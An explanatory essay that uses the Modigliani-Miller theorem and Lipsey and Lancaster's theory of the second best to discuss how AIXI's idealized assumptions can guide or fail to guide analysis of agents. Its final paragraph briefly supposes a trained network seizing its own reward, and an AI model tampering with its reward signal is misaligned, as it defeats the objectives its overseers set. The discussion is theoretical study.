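Some idealized theorems are useful because their conditions show where to look when the conclusion is false. The standard example in finance comes from *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (Modigliani and Miller, 1958), which showed that under ideal conditions, a company's total value doesn't depend on how much of its money comes from borrowing and how much from shareholders. Gifford (1998) reports that Merton Miller explained the idea in court with a joke about the baseball player Yogi Berra, who asks for his pizza in eight slices instead of four because he is hungry.

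Suppose two companies run identical businesses that earn $100 a year on average. Company U has no debt, and its shares are worth $1,000. Company L owes $500 at 5% interest, and its shares are worth $600, so investors value it at $1,100 in total. Somebody who owns 10% of L's shares can do the following:

1. Sell the shares for $60.
2. Borrow $50 at 5% interest.
3. Buy 10% of U for $100 and keep the remaining $10.

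If the companies earn $X$, the investor used to receive $0.1(X - 25)$, because L pays $25 in interest. She now receives $0.1X$ from U and pays $2.50 in interest, which is the same amount for any $X$. The extra $10 is free, so investors will keep selling L and buying U until the two companies have the same total value.

The argument requires that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies and trade without cost. The magazine *CFO* summarizes the conditions as perfect markets, no taxes and no bankruptcy costs. If financing does affect a company's value, at least one condition must be false, and economists can often calculate how much that changes the value. For example, with a 25% tax on profits after interest, L's debt saves it $6.25 in tax each year. If the debt is permanent, that saving is worth $125 today (ignoring investors' own taxes).

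This use of the theorem doesn't depend on Friedman's selection argument. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026) point out that pressure on companies to increase their value plays no role in it.

AIXI's defenders claim a similar use for its assumptions. Wyeth, for example, recommends starting with a theory in which only the agent's actions affect the world, and correcting that assumption where it fails. This method works well for Solomonoff's theorem on prediction. If a Solomonoff predictor kept making large errors, the source wouldn't be computable, the forecasts would be influencing the source, or the predictor would be a poor approximation.

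Looking for a false assumption works less well for AIXI's actions, because no theorem guarantees that AIXI will do well even if all its assumptions are true. With a dogmatic prior, it can do badly forever even if every assumption holds and nothing interferes with its hardware, memory or reward. A narrower result is closer to Modigliani and Miller's. A Bayesian agent converges to optimal behavior if its horizon keeps growing and it can recover from every mistake, so a lasting failure would mean that one of the theorem's conditions was false.

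### The theory of the second best

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that, in economics, correcting one of several false assumptions is not always an improvement. If something prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Their result is called the theory of the second best.

Suppose a monopoly sells a product that costs $20 a unit to make, and each unit causes $50 of pollution damage that the company doesn't pay for. Buyers will take $Q$ units at a price of $100 - Q$ dollars. A government could break up the monopoly, tax the pollution at $50 a unit, or do both. The table shows how much the industry would then produce, and the total benefit to society after subtracting production costs and pollution damage.

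| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 units, $400 | 15 units, $337.50 |
| Competition | 80 units, −$800 | 30 units, $450 |

Making both reforms gives the best result, but either one alone makes things worse. The monopoly had been limiting pollution by producing less than a competitive industry would.

Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts, is a good test of whether repairs to AIXI can behave this way. AIXI's hypotheses don't explain its actions, and its probabilities can add up to less than one. Correcting only the first defect can stop the agent from reliably learning a simple environment that AIXI learns, but correcting both removes the failure.

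So a partial repair of AIXI can lose a guarantee that the original had. The parallel with Lipsey and Lancaster is limited, because Wyeth and Hutter proved the failure only for a case where an adversary chooses the actions. The theorems also concern predictions, while Lipsey and Lancaster compared how good outcomes were.

AIXI explores partly because it assumes that it will make good use of whatever it discovers. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own behavior, and if the prediction is too pessimistic, it may miss a reward that AIXI would have found.

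Other partial repairs do help. The version of AIXI that recalculates its choices could adapt to an electrode that swapped its actions, although it still had no hypothesis about damage to its own reasoning. The theory of the second best implies that removing a false assumption isn't enough to show that the new model is better, so each repair needs its own proof, but it doesn't imply that partial repairs usually fail.

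### Evidence from markets

AIXI differs from economic models in how it can be checked. Economists can observe what happens to borrowing when a government changes its taxes, or to sales when a price rises. Simon could point to evidence on costs that was hard to reconcile with the theory of maximizing firms. The theory requires a firm's average costs to rise eventually as the firm grows, but in many industries they seemed to stay level or fall.

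Such evidence doesn't always settle a dispute quickly. In *The Modigliani-Miller Propositions After Thirty Years*, Miller (1988) thought that only some of the arguments were over after three decades of scrutiny and often bitter controversy. But economists on both sides could look at the same companies.

Nobody can run AIXI, so nobody can observe how it behaves. People can run approximations of it, but when one fails, the cause may be the approximation rather than AIXI itself. There is plenty of data on trained networks, but it tests whether those networks behave like AIXI. If a network passed up a safe and easy chance to seize its reward, that would be evidence against using AIXI to predict the network, but it would not affect the theorems about AIXI or correct a mistaken belief about what AIXI would do.
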